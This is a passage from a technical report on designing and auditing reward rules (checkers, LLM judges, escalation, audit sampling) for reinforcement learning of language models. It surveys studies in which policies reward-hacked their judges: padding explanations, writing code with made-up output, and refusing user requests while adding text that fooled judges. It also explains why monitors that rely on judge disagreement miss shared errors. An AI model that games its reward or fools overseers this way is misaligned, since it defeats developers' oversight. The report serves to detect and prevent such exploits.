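A proof certifies only the formal statement, which may not be a faithful translation of the original problem. If the translated assumptions contradict each other, for example, Lean will accept a proof of any answer. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the full pipeline accepted were correct, compared with 75.9% for the language-model judge. The pipeline also failed to certify 12% of correct answers, so ResZero sometimes pushes the policy away from a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that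 reported 4,833 findings across five collections of formal problems, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

Much weaker outside evidence can still help if it doesn't determine the result by itself. In another cited study, a verifier that used software tools had a precision of only 25% to 39%. Using its verdicts to adjust the weight of each vote beat plain majority voting in all 15 comparisons, but using them to filter out answers made results worse.

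### Buying trusted labels where they matter

A developer who can afford some trusted labels has to decide which prompts to spend them on. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measured the value of a label by how much it would change the advantages. If $A_i$ is rollout $i$'s advantage under the true answer and $\tilde A_i$ is its advantage under the majority answer, the gap is

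$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G} (A_i - \tilde A_i)^2}$$

Suppose five of eight rollouts give the same answer. If that answer is wrong and the other three are correct, the true answer reverses every advantage and the gap is 5.66. If all eight are wrong, the true answer only removes a false signal and the gap is 2.83. If the majority is right, the gap is zero and the label changes nothing.

Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict the gap from the policy's internal activations, the spread of answers and the length of the rollouts. They keep the majority answer where it looks reliable, buy labels for the 20% of prompts with the largest predicted gaps among the rest, and drop the remaining prompts. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. In the second, third and fourth rows, the majority vote labeled the other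 80% of prompts.

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% bought | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% bought by spread of answers | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% bought by true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| Full method | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Buying labels at random did no better than buying none, and training still collapsed. Targeting the largest gaps largely prevented the collapse but did not raise the smallest model's score. Much of the full method's advantage probably comes from dropping unreliable labels. Even policies trained only on randomly bought labels did better than those that also used majority labels for the other prompts. A developer who buys labels should therefore not assume that training on majority labels for the remaining prompts is harmless.

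The experiment took its trusted labels from an existing answer key, but people would have to produce them for a new task. Labeling 20% of 17,000 problems means producing 3,400 labels. That would take about 2,700 hours at 47 minutes per label, the time Sun and colleagues needed per case to judge recordings of computer use.

People also make mistakes on unfamiliar material. In experiments by Carro and colleagues with 507 human participants, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy on two-option questions from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from only one advocate did not help. Weighted voting in groups did best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Debate can make people better judges, but verdicts this inaccurate are a poor substitute for the trusted labels an audit needs.

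### When to leave a task out

A task belongs in training only if the developer has evidence that J is positive on the current policy's rollouts. Suppose an audit finds that a judge accepts 60 of 100 correct rollouts and 50 of 100 wrong ones. The estimate of J is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.24, so training might be making the policy worse. The developer could check more rollouts or test whether a critique improves the judge. If neither shows that J is positive, and no proof, test or affordable label can replace the judge, it is better to leave the task out.

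A task is also better left out of training when no trusted verdict exists, because an audit then has nothing to compare the judge with. Dropping only the disputed rollouts wouldn't be enough, since the overseers' agreements on such a task may be just as unreliable. The policy may not improve at a task that is left out, but the results from *JURY-RL* and Wang and colleagues suggest that a missing reward usually does less damage than an unreliable one. The developer can keep the prompts and return to them when a better checker or expert labels become available.

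## How training seeks out what the rule does not check

A positive J in an audit describes only the current policy's rollouts. Each later update makes accepted behaviors more common, including those the overseers accept by mistake. Errors that the escalation rule corrects receive little or no reward, so the errors most likely to become more common over a long run are those the rule misses. This can happen even if the policy doesn't know the rule.

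### What a wrong rollout can earn

In the running example, a stronger judge decides the disagreements and accepts 3% of the wrong rollouts it sees. The reward for a wrong rollout therefore depends on how many of the original overseers accept it:

| Overseers that accept it | Wrong rollouts | What the rule does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4,498 | Rejects it | 0 |
| One | 500 | Asks the stronger judge | 0.03 |
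| Both | 2 | Accepts it without another check | 1 |

At the start of training, the stronger judge's mistakes account for about 15 of the 17 wrong rollouts that receive a reward. But a strategy that reliably fools both overseers receives about 33 times as much reward per rollout as one that fools only one overseer. If the policy produces that strategy often enough for training to reinforce it, it can become the main source of error.

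Confidence thresholds leave a similar gap. Suppose a weaker judge escalates a case to a stronger one when its confidence is below 90%. If a misleading argument leaves the weaker judge 70% confident in the wrong verdict, the case goes to the stronger judge, which will probably reject the argument. If the argument leaves the weaker judge 95% confident, it receives the full reward, so training favors misleading arguments that are more convincing.

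When the program drops disputed rollouts, the policy's behavior on such cases depends on what it happens to learn from other rollouts. Dropping them can also overstate progress. If four of eight rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.5. If two of the four failures change just enough to cause disputes and the program drops them, the mean of the remaining six is 0.67, although the policy solves no more problems than before.

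Some rules penalize the policy for escalation. A developer might subtract 0.2 from the reward of every escalated rollout to reduce judge calls. A correct answer in an unusual form would then earn 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 on average if it caused a dispute, compared with 1 for an answer that both overseers accept. The policy would learn to avoid disputes, either by writing in familiar forms or by making errors that neither overseer notices. A falling rate of disagreement can therefore mean that answers are improving or that errors are getting harder to detect.

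### How fast an accepted error can spread

A simple model shows how quickly a rare error can take over. Suppose a wrongly accepted behavior starts at 2% of rollouts and always earns 1, while all other attempts earn 0.5 on average. At each step, the program multiplies the probability of each behavior by exp(0.1 × its average reward), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If $p_t$ is the behavior's share after $t$ steps, its odds are

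$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{0.1(1-0.5)t} = \frac{1}{49}\,e^{0.05t}$$

The share reaches half when $e^{0.05t} = 49$, which takes $\ln(49)/0.05 \approx 78$ steps. The next table assumes that the other attempts earn their rewards honestly.

| Step | Share of the wrongly accepted behavior | Average reward | Correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.51 | 49% |
| 40 | 13% | 0.57 | 43% |
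| 78 | 50% | 0.75 | 25% |
| 100 | 75% | 0.88 | 12% |

The takeover is slower when the gap between the two rewards is smaller. It takes 49 steps if the other attempts earn 0.2, as they might on hard prompts, and 195 steps if they earn 0.8.

The model's most important omission is that honest attempts can improve. It treats them as a single behavior that always succeeds half the time. If the program instead reweights each kind of answer separately, correct answers, which also earn 1, grow as fast as the wrongly accepted behavior, while answers that earn nothing die out. The wrongly accepted share then never exceeds 0.02/(0.02 + 0.49), or about 4%. A takeover therefore depends on the error being easier to learn than the task.

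The model also leaves out chance. With 256 rollouts per step, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 rollouts appears only about once every 39 steps. The model does not include a KL penalty, the limits on each update, or the effect that learning on one prompt has on others. The factor of 0.1 is arbitrary, so 78 steps is not a forecast for any real run.

### Random and systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with systematic errors, which a policy can learn to trigger. As in the theory by Rad and colleagues, a random error depends only on whether the rollout is correct. A systematic error depends on the prompt or on something in the rollout, such as its format or a particular word, so its rate can change as the policy's writing changes.

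They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract long decimal numbers. This task has an exact checker, so they could add errors to it on purpose and still know which answers were correct. Each run lasted up to 500 steps, with four rollouts per problem. The table shows how often the trained models solved new problems on a single attempt. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

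| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
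| Accepts anything containing a certain word linked to code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic rejections mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, though, OLMo had not caught up by the end of the run. Policies can learn to avoid systematic rejections. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to write answers that the language detector misclassified. Both then improved at arithmetic.

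Systematic acceptances did lasting damage. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from and its accuracy leveled off, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. The polite word had the same effect, because the policy added it to otherwise sensible solutions.

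The word linked to code caused a collapse. The policy stopped doing the arithmetic and earned the reward by writing code and making up the output, rather than just inserting the word into its usual solutions.

### When a lower error rate ends worse

To predict which errors cause a plateau and which cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

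Here $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that rollout $i$ would have under a perfect checker. In the earlier group of four, where A and D are correct, the true advantages of A, B, C and D are +1, −1, −1 and +1. A phrase that appears in A, B and D has a conditional advantage of +0.33, so rewarding it also tends to reward correct work. If the phrase appears in B, C and D instead, its conditional advantage is −0.33, and rewarding it tends to reinforce mistakes.

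They then ran OLMo with 51 different three-word phrases as triggers, one run for each. Every phrase appeared in between 5% and 15% of the outputs at the start. Four of their examples show the pattern:

| Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Plateau |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Plateau |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Collapse |
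| 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Almost no effect |

A phrase linked to good work spreads even if it starts out rare, because training reinforces it along with the correct answers. A rare phrase linked to bad work tends to disappear as correct answers become more common. A phrase is dangerous when it is common at the start and linked to bad work.

A lower error rate can therefore lead to a worse result. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of the checker that accepted approximate answers, so that it accepted errors only above the right answer or only below it. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes, but the policies trained with it ended up worse, especially OLMo. If the right answer is 80, rewarding everything from 80 to 88 teaches the policy to overestimate, while rewarding everything from 72 to 88 doesn't push it in either direction. An escalation rule could create the same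 problem if the stronger judge caught errors in one direction but not the other.

The outcome also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the word linked to code, so that error had no effect on it. However, accepting approximate answers, which only made the base models plateau, made this model collapse at all but the smallest tolerance. The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all the errors were artificial, and the task was simple arithmetic.

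### Occasional trusted verdicts

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays but only slowed the collapse. Using it on every second step prevented the collapse.

In most of these runs the policy kept producing the trigger, and the faulty checker's false-positive rate still rose to 100%. This explains why so few trusted steps can end a plateau. Once every rollout contains the trigger, the faulty checker accepts them all, so every advantage on its steps is zero and the policy learns only from the exact checker. The improvement lasts only as long as the trusted verdicts continue, because the policy has learned to produce answers that the faulty checker accepts whether or not they are right.

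A collapse is harder to prevent because, between trusted steps, the faulty checker undoes the progress. But the error doesn't have to be eliminated for the policy to stop exploiting it. When the word linked to code earned a wrong answer the reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word at all. Doing so would have earned 0.5 on average, which is less than the policy can earn by learning the arithmetic.

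### Errors that change the ranking

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* compared verifiers that had more realistic faults with an exact verifier. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A program could identify exactly which facts had determined the decision, so it could score every explanation for citing those facts and leaving out the others.

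Before training, the experimenters measured each faulty verifier's selection error, which is the probability that it gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with ties counting as half an error. They then trained the policy for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731.

| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Can't tell some related facts apart | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
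| Misreads each cited fact 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Doesn't penalize irrelevant facts | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Checks only "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Where there are two scores, they come from different random seeds. The verifier that didn't penalize irrelevant facts scored the first of its two policies at 0.940 at the end of training, but the true score was 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations, citing about eight facts when three would have been enough. With the verifier that checked only the decision, nearly every rollout got the decision right, so the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

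Verifiers can give wrong scores without doing harm if they still rank the explanations roughly correctly. One that used an outdated version of the access rules scored explanations much too low, yet its policies reached 0.875 and 0.840. A language-model judge also did well, at 0.865, although the experimenters tried it only once.

For the same amount of ranking error, verifiers that scored too generously did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too harshly. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The damage from ignoring irrelevant facts was 0.218 in the original runs but only 0.017 to 0.096 in the replications. The results support the claim that generous errors are worse, but they can't be used to predict how much damage a particular verifier will do.

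A developer could test an escalation rule the same way, by comparing pairs of rollouts and checking which gets the higher final reward. The pairs should include flaws that the current policy rarely shows. The test cases here included padded explanations, so the audit could expose the weakness before any policy had learned to exploit it.

### When the strongest judge is fooled too

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* studies policies trained against weaker copies of a strong judge. The strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. The experimenters trained smaller Qwen models to predict its scores, some with written reasoning and some without, and trained policies against these small judges for up to 1,200 steps.

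With judges that didn't reason, most policies eventually earned the maximum score from the small judge while the strong judge's scores fell. Larger judges delayed this, but neither a KL penalty nor rubrics written by the strong judge prevented it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that such a divergence is good evidence of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing better work, because a constant bias in either judge would shift all its scores equally and couldn't make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. An escalation rule triggered by disagreement could have caught many of these errors.

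For policies trained with judges that did reason, the strong judge's scores also rose, slowly until between steps 700 and 1,000 and then quickly. One of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, had learned to refuse the user's request and add text that made the refusal look correct to a judge. All 100 of the outputs that the experimenters read used this strategy. Rewriting the strong judge's instructions to target it did not help.

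The exploit also worked on a third judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the Llama policy's outputs to those of a standard model about 90% of the time when grading the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard. A rule that escalates when these three judges disagree would have missed most of the problem. The exploit worked less well for two other policies trained in the same way, which scored lower on this benchmark.

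The small judges' accuracy before training did not indicate a problem. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the strong judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge used to train the Llama policy scored 85.9.

How the reasoning judges were trained may matter more. They had first learned to imitate the strong judge's written reasoning. When the experimenters skipped that step, the policies fooled the small judge but still scored low with the strong judge. Imitation probably passed on some of the strong judge's weaknesses along with its skill. A developer who trains a small overseer on the reasoning of the judge at the top of the chain may therefore get a better overseer but lose disagreement between the two as a warning sign.

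### When the rubric is wrong

Judges can also agree because they all apply the same faulty rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated this problem from ordinary judging errors. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b to apply the rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses. They counted a newly credited criterion as a mistake only if all three panel members rejected it.

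The share of new credits on medical questions that were undeserved rose to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger one. The weak judge made about seven times as many such mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it was supposed to state, or when it covered a related topic instead of the required one. Escalating from the weaker judge to the stronger one would probably leave some of these mistakes uncorrected.

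A stronger judge could not fix flaws in the rubrics. After medical training with this judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but mostly preferred the untrained model's responses when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

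The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Suppose a rubric gives one point for each of ten facts and has no penalty for false statements. A response with all ten facts and five false claims scores 10, while an accurate response with nine of the facts scores 9. Every judge that applies this rubric correctly will score the first response higher, so the judges will not disagree.

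The stronger judge still helped, as overall quality on medical questions fell by 0.95 points with it and by 2.26 with the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues show only that rubric scores, length and false claims rose together, not that the rubrics' balance caused the decline. But their comparison suggests having one overseer evaluate the whole response without seeing the rubric, so that some of the rubric's faults will show up as disagreements that the rule can escalate.

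### Errors that policies don't exploit

Many errors never lead to this. The best counter-evidence comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which trained small models on 250 programming tasks, rewarding them using either the original weak tests or a much larger set. Zhang preregistered the main comparison. After 400 steps, the models trained with the larger set were only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks, and the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75 points.

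Rewards for wrong programs were at their long-run level from the first training steps, and the untrained models had already produced the same kinds of wrong output. All 55 wrong programs in the largest group of errors were different. This probably limited the damage, because a wrong program that passes the tests for one task seldom helps with another, whereas a phrase that persuades a judge can work on every prompt.

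A model can fail to exploit a reward error even when the error works on every prompt. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a bonus for irrelevant features such as certain words or praise of its own answer. In two of eight runs, the model never exploited the bonus. In the other six, it started after 68 to 478 steps, and exploitation then usually grew quickly. The model took 460 and 478 steps to start exploiting the two features least associated with successful answers early in training, but only 68 and 116 steps for the two most associated. This fits the finding by Egashira and colleagues that errors spread more easily when they accompany good work.

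Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked out how to predict which error a policy will exploit first. They studied 14 known types of worthless answer that some judges accept. For each type, they multiplied the number of rollouts per step by the share of rollouts in which the policy produces it and the judge's false-positive rate for it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

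If the policy gives an answer 4% of the time and the judge accepts it half the time, the answer's exposure at 256 rollouts per step is about 5 rewarded rollouts per step. Their untrained policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced any of the 14 types in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03. The policy exploited none of the 14 types in three control runs of 300 steps.

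To study exploitation, Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy to give such answers more often. The policy then exploited at least one type of these answers in 12 of 33 runs, and the first type it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The type with the highest false-positive rate was exploited first in only six of those 12 runs. This may help explain why the fine-tuned appeal model tested by Huang and colleagues failed in training while the original didn't, since the fine-tuned model accepted two of the most dangerous types far more often than the original did.

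In these 33 runs, no answer with an exposure below 1.92 took hold, and the policy exploited errors only on hard prompts, where honest attempts earn little reward. Both results broadly agree with the growth model, but rarity mattered more than in the model. Halving a behavior's starting share in the model delays its takeover by only about 14 steps, whereas halving the exposure in these experiments roughly doubled the time before exploitation began.

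For an escalation rule, the false-positive rate in the exposure formula should cover the whole rule, including the stronger judge's mistakes. A developer can then estimate which known weaknesses to address first. Blocking only the worst one may not gain much time. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the answer that a policy had exploited, the policy exploited a different one, and the first exploitation came only 10 to 20 steps later. In several other runs, an answer that started with lower exposure but that the judge accepted more often overtook the first one. In three of these runs, its starting exposure was between 0.89 and 1.46.

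The encouraging results come mostly from small policies and short runs. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, three of the six cases of exploitation began at steps 301, 460 and 478, so a 300-step run would have missed them. The strategy that fooled gpt-oss-120b took even longer to succeed, at 700 steps or more. A few hundred steps without trouble are therefore weak evidence that a longer run with the same rule will be safe.

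## Writing the rule down and auditing it during a run

If a developer leaves part of an escalation rule unwritten, the code's default behavior applies. For example, a judge call that times out might count as a reward of 0. The rule below is for the running example, in which the checker errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. A period is 10,000 rollouts, or about 20 training steps of 512 rollouts each.

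### A complete rule

1. Run the checker and the judge on every rollout. An appeal alone would be cheaper, but it would not show which of the checker's acceptances the judge disputes.
2. On mathematics, let the checker's acceptances stand, because 96% of the rollouts that only the checker accepts are correct. On programming, let failed tests stand and have the judge confirm each pass, because incomplete tests err by accepting.
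3. If the checker rejects a mathematics answer and the judge accepts it, ask the stronger judge, whose verdict is final. In the running example, these 1,112 calls remove 584 errors.
4. Cap these calls at 1,300 per period. If there are more disputes, choose at random which to escalate and exclude the rest, because a stricter trigger would give the policy the least scrutiny when its outputs are most unfamiliar.
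5. If the stronger judge returns a tie or no clear verdict, exclude the rollout, because either original verdict could easily be right.
6. Retry a failed call or an unreadable verdict once, then exclude the rollout and log the fault. A default reward of 0, as in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, would count a technical fault against the policy.
7. To exclude a rollout, delete it before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation, but still divide the update by the original group size, so that the remaining rollouts don't gain weight. Remove the whole prompt if its reference is wrong, because every rollout for it may have the wrong reward.
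8. Each period, have auditors who can't see the verdicts check 50 random rollouts that both overseers accepted and 10 from each other cell of the agreement table, one per prompt. If any of the 50 is wrong, check 250 more from that cell, because disagreement never exposes these errors.
9. Log every original verdict, whether the trigger fired, who decided, the reward, the reason for any exclusion, and the version of each model, prompt and parser. The final reward alone doesn't show how often the overseers disagreed.
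10. Pause the run if more than six of those 300 rollouts are wrong or more than 5% of judge calls fail. Resume from the last checkpoint that passed an audit, because Egashira and colleagues found that policies usually kept producing a rewarded trigger even after trusted verdicts returned. Take a task type out of training if its audits no longer show a positive J, because training on it may favor wrong answers.

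On the running example, this rule accepts 98.0% of correct rollouts and 0.7% of wrong ones, so J is 0.97. The stronger judge's calls cost about $148 per period. The cap on calls and the 5% limit are matters of judgment, and a developer should adjust them.

The log should separate failed calls from unreadable verdicts, even though the rule excludes both. According to its documentation, NVIDIA's NeMo Gym library of training environments writes failed calls to a separate file and leaves them out of the aggregate results. It gives unreadable verdicts a fixed reward, which is 0.5 in the worked example.

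A policy may learn to write answers that confuse the judge, though it can't bring down a server that way. Under this rule, a wrong answer escapes its penalty if the judge gives no readable verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem at its source. The judge was itself trained with a reward of −8 for an unreadable verdict and no lower than about −6 for a readable one, however wrong.

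### What to watch

Statistics from the overseers' own verdicts can't rule out errors that the overseers share. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a single verifier that never rejects a correct answer. Two runs can have the same verifier, prompts and starting policy, but every accepted answer is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the training updates and the logs have the same distribution. A monitor that reads only the logs will therefore raise false alarms in the first run as often as true ones in the second. The same reasoning applies to answers that several overseers accept, unless the logs include trusted verdicts.

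The statistics can still help a developer decide where to look. The next table applies the rule to four versions of the running example:

- the original example;
- a policy that has improved from 50% to 80% correct;
- a policy that has learned the checker's preferred format, so the checker accepts half of the correct answers it used to reject;
- a policy that has learned to fool the checker with 298 wrong answers that used to fool only the judge.

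| Signal | Original | More correct answers | Better format | Fools both overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to the stronger judge | 11.1% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Checker overturned, as a share of those | 55% | 80% | 39% | 74% |
| Overseers agree | 84.4% | 81.0% | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Average training reward | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Correct rollouts | 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong, among joint acceptances | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 7.2% |

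The escalation rate falls here, from 11% to 8%, only in the two cases where the policy solves no more problems than before, so a drop can be mistaken for progress. When the policy does improve, the rate rises slightly, because correct answers cause more of these disputes than wrong ones do. The agreement rate is just as misleading, since it falls when the policy improves and rises when the policy fools both overseers.

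The share of verdicts overturned is more informative, but still ambiguous. A fall can mean that the checker is making fewer mistakes or that the stronger judge has become too lenient on the policy's current outputs. A rise can mean that the policy has started using a correct format that the checker doesn't recognize, in which case the checker needs repair, or that the judge has started accepting wrong answers. In the table, the share is 74% for the policy that fools both overseers, close to the 80% for the improved policy.

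In the altered version of the example described earlier, the 298 wrong answers had previously fooled neither overseer. None of these three signals changes in that version, and the training reward rises by only three points.

The share of data dropped should be reported separately for each task type, language and answer format, because the average can hide uneven losses. If it rises for one type, the judge's verdicts on those tasks may be unstable, or the policy may have learned a way to avoid penalties. *Judging the Judges* also recommends auditing the trained policy separately for biases that all its judges share, particularly in medicine and science.

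### Comparing training reward with audited reward

The audited reward is the average reward that trusted verdicts would have given. The auditor estimates it from the sampled cells, weighting each by its size, and compares it with the training reward. In one of Verma's runs, the training reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving at its last checkpoint.

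A growing gap matters more than a steady one, since the verifier with outdated rules in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* scored explanations 0.3 to 0.4 too low without harming the policies trained with it. *SeekJudge* (2026), which studies rewards for computer-use agents, uses a measure that ignores constant differences. It subtracts the rise in the pass rate under rule-based checks during training from the rise in the judge's pass rate.

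An overseer that supplies none of the reward can give an easy early warning that the policy is exploiting the overseer that does. When *VeriGate* tested a process reward model as the only reward, that model's scores rose quickly while the checker's scores on the same policy stayed almost flat. The warning fails if the exploit also fools the second overseer.

Someone also has to read the rollouts, because a measure chosen in advance can miss the exploit. A length check would have missed the policies that padded their explanations in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. In one run, the average number of cited facts rose from 6.0 to 7.5 while the number of words fell from 65 to 57. Automated readers can help. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent with no knowledge of the judge flagged all six runs in which the policies of Wang and colleagues had exploited their rewards.

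### How many agreements to audit

Suppose 300 of the 4,170 rollouts that both overseers accept are wrong. The chance that a random sample of 50 contains none of them is

$$\left(1 - \frac{300}{4170}\right)^{50} \approx 2.4\%$$

Fifty checks are therefore enough to reveal a problem of this size, but not to measure it precisely. If four of the 50 are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 3% to 19%. If 22 of 300 are wrong, it runs from about 5% to 11%.

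Rarer errors take larger samples to detect. If 1% of the joint acceptances are wrong, a sample of 50 contains none of the errors 61% of the time, and a sample of 300 contains none 5% of the time. Finding no errors in 300 checks gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate of $1 - 0.05^{1/300}$, or just under 1%, which is about 41 wrong answers among the 4,170.

The rule's two-stage audit usually needs only the first 50 checks, which find no errors in more than 97% of periods at the running example's original error rate. If the error rate is 7.2%, the first 50 checks find at least one error 97.6% of the time, and the full 300 will almost certainly find more than six errors. If the rate is 1%, the audit pauses the run in only about 3% of periods.

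The audits must also be frequent enough to catch a wrongly accepted behavior before it spreads. In the earlier growth model, such a behavior starts at 2% of all rollouts and 3.9% of accepted ones. An audit of 50 accepted rollouts would miss it 14% of the time at the start, and 0.5% of the time by step 20, when it makes up 10% of accepted rollouts. A developer who waited until step 100 for the next audit would find it in three-quarters of all rollouts. Pooling several small audits gives a tighter interval only if the error rate has stayed the same, which the developer can't assume.

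Random samples also can't reveal an exploit that the policy hasn't found yet. A developer can test for such exploits by keeping a fixed set of bad answers and running every overseer on it each period. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) built such a set from 1,000 responses, split evenly among those that had no final answer, were irrelevant, were plausible but wrong, or attacked the judge. Removing the program that checked the judge's work raised the false-positive rate on responses without a final answer to 15.1%, which an audit of ordinary responses would have missed because accuracy on those stayed at about 95%.

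### Splitting the budget between disputes and agreements

Using every stronger-judge verdict on disputes improves the rewards for disputed rollouts but leaves none for measuring the rest. Suppose the developer can get 1,500 verdicts per period and the rule requires 1,112 of them. Using the other 388 on rollouts that only the checker accepts would remove about as many false positives as it added false negatives, so they are more useful on a random sample of rollouts that both overseers accept.

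The stronger judge works best as a first filter in the audit. If 28 of the 388 joint acceptances (7.2%) are wrong and the judge's errors are independent of the overseers', it rejects about 45 rollouts, of which 27 are wrong and 18 are correct. People then need to check only those 45. But if the judge shares 60% of the overseers' false acceptances, as in the earlier example, it catches only 11 of the 28. People should therefore also check some of the rollouts it accepts.

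For trusted checks, a standard result from survey sampling gives the split that best estimates the total number of wrongly rewarded rollouts. If cell $c$ contains $N_c$ rewarded rollouts and a share $q_c$ of them are wrong, the number of checks should be proportional to

$$N_c\sqrt{q_c(1-q_c)}$$

If the developer uses estimates from the previous audit and that audit found no errors among the joint acceptances, $q_c$ is 0 and the formula assigns them no checks. Using the upper bound on $q_c$ instead avoids this problem. After 200 clean checks, the bound is 1.5%, and joint acceptances get about 72% of the checks, which is close to the rule's split of 50 and 10.

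An uneven split can make estimates for the full population noisier, because each check in a lightly sampled cell represents many rollouts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) reports this effect after weighting its judge-validation results to match the full population. The log should also record why each case was in the audit. The human labels in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take planted shortcuts, came mostly from difficult cases, many of which its two judges disagreed on. Each judge matched 19 of 25 clear human labels, but the paper calls this a targeted audit, not an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

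Audit results can also feed into training. Moya and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model that had to replace digits in a sequence, with a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Ordinary training raised the acceptance rate to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of answers were correct. They then used audited answers to push each update away from known errors without slowing the rise in acceptance. With a quarter of accepted answers audited, 95.2% were correct, compared with 97.2% when all were audited. This is encouraging, but the task was simple and the experimenters had deliberately taught the starting model to exploit the checker. In the running example, auditing a quarter of accepted answers would take more than 1,200 checks per period, which is realistic only if a program provides the trusted verdicts.

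### Changing thresholds during a run

Changing the escalation threshold makes the monitoring figures harder to interpret. If a developer requires stronger evidence before escalating, the escalation rate falls even if the policy hasn't changed. Before switching rules, it is worth applying both versions to stored rollouts from several checkpoints. The difference between the two sets of results is the effect of the new rule, and any remaining trend comes from the policy.

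A threshold chosen from a small recent audit may also fit noise. One of Verma's evaluations gave a different ranking with 500 samples than with 36. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets thresholds on held-out data, separately for each judge and environment, so that 5% of honest responses raise a false alarm. Separate thresholds are necessary because judges use different parts of the same scale.

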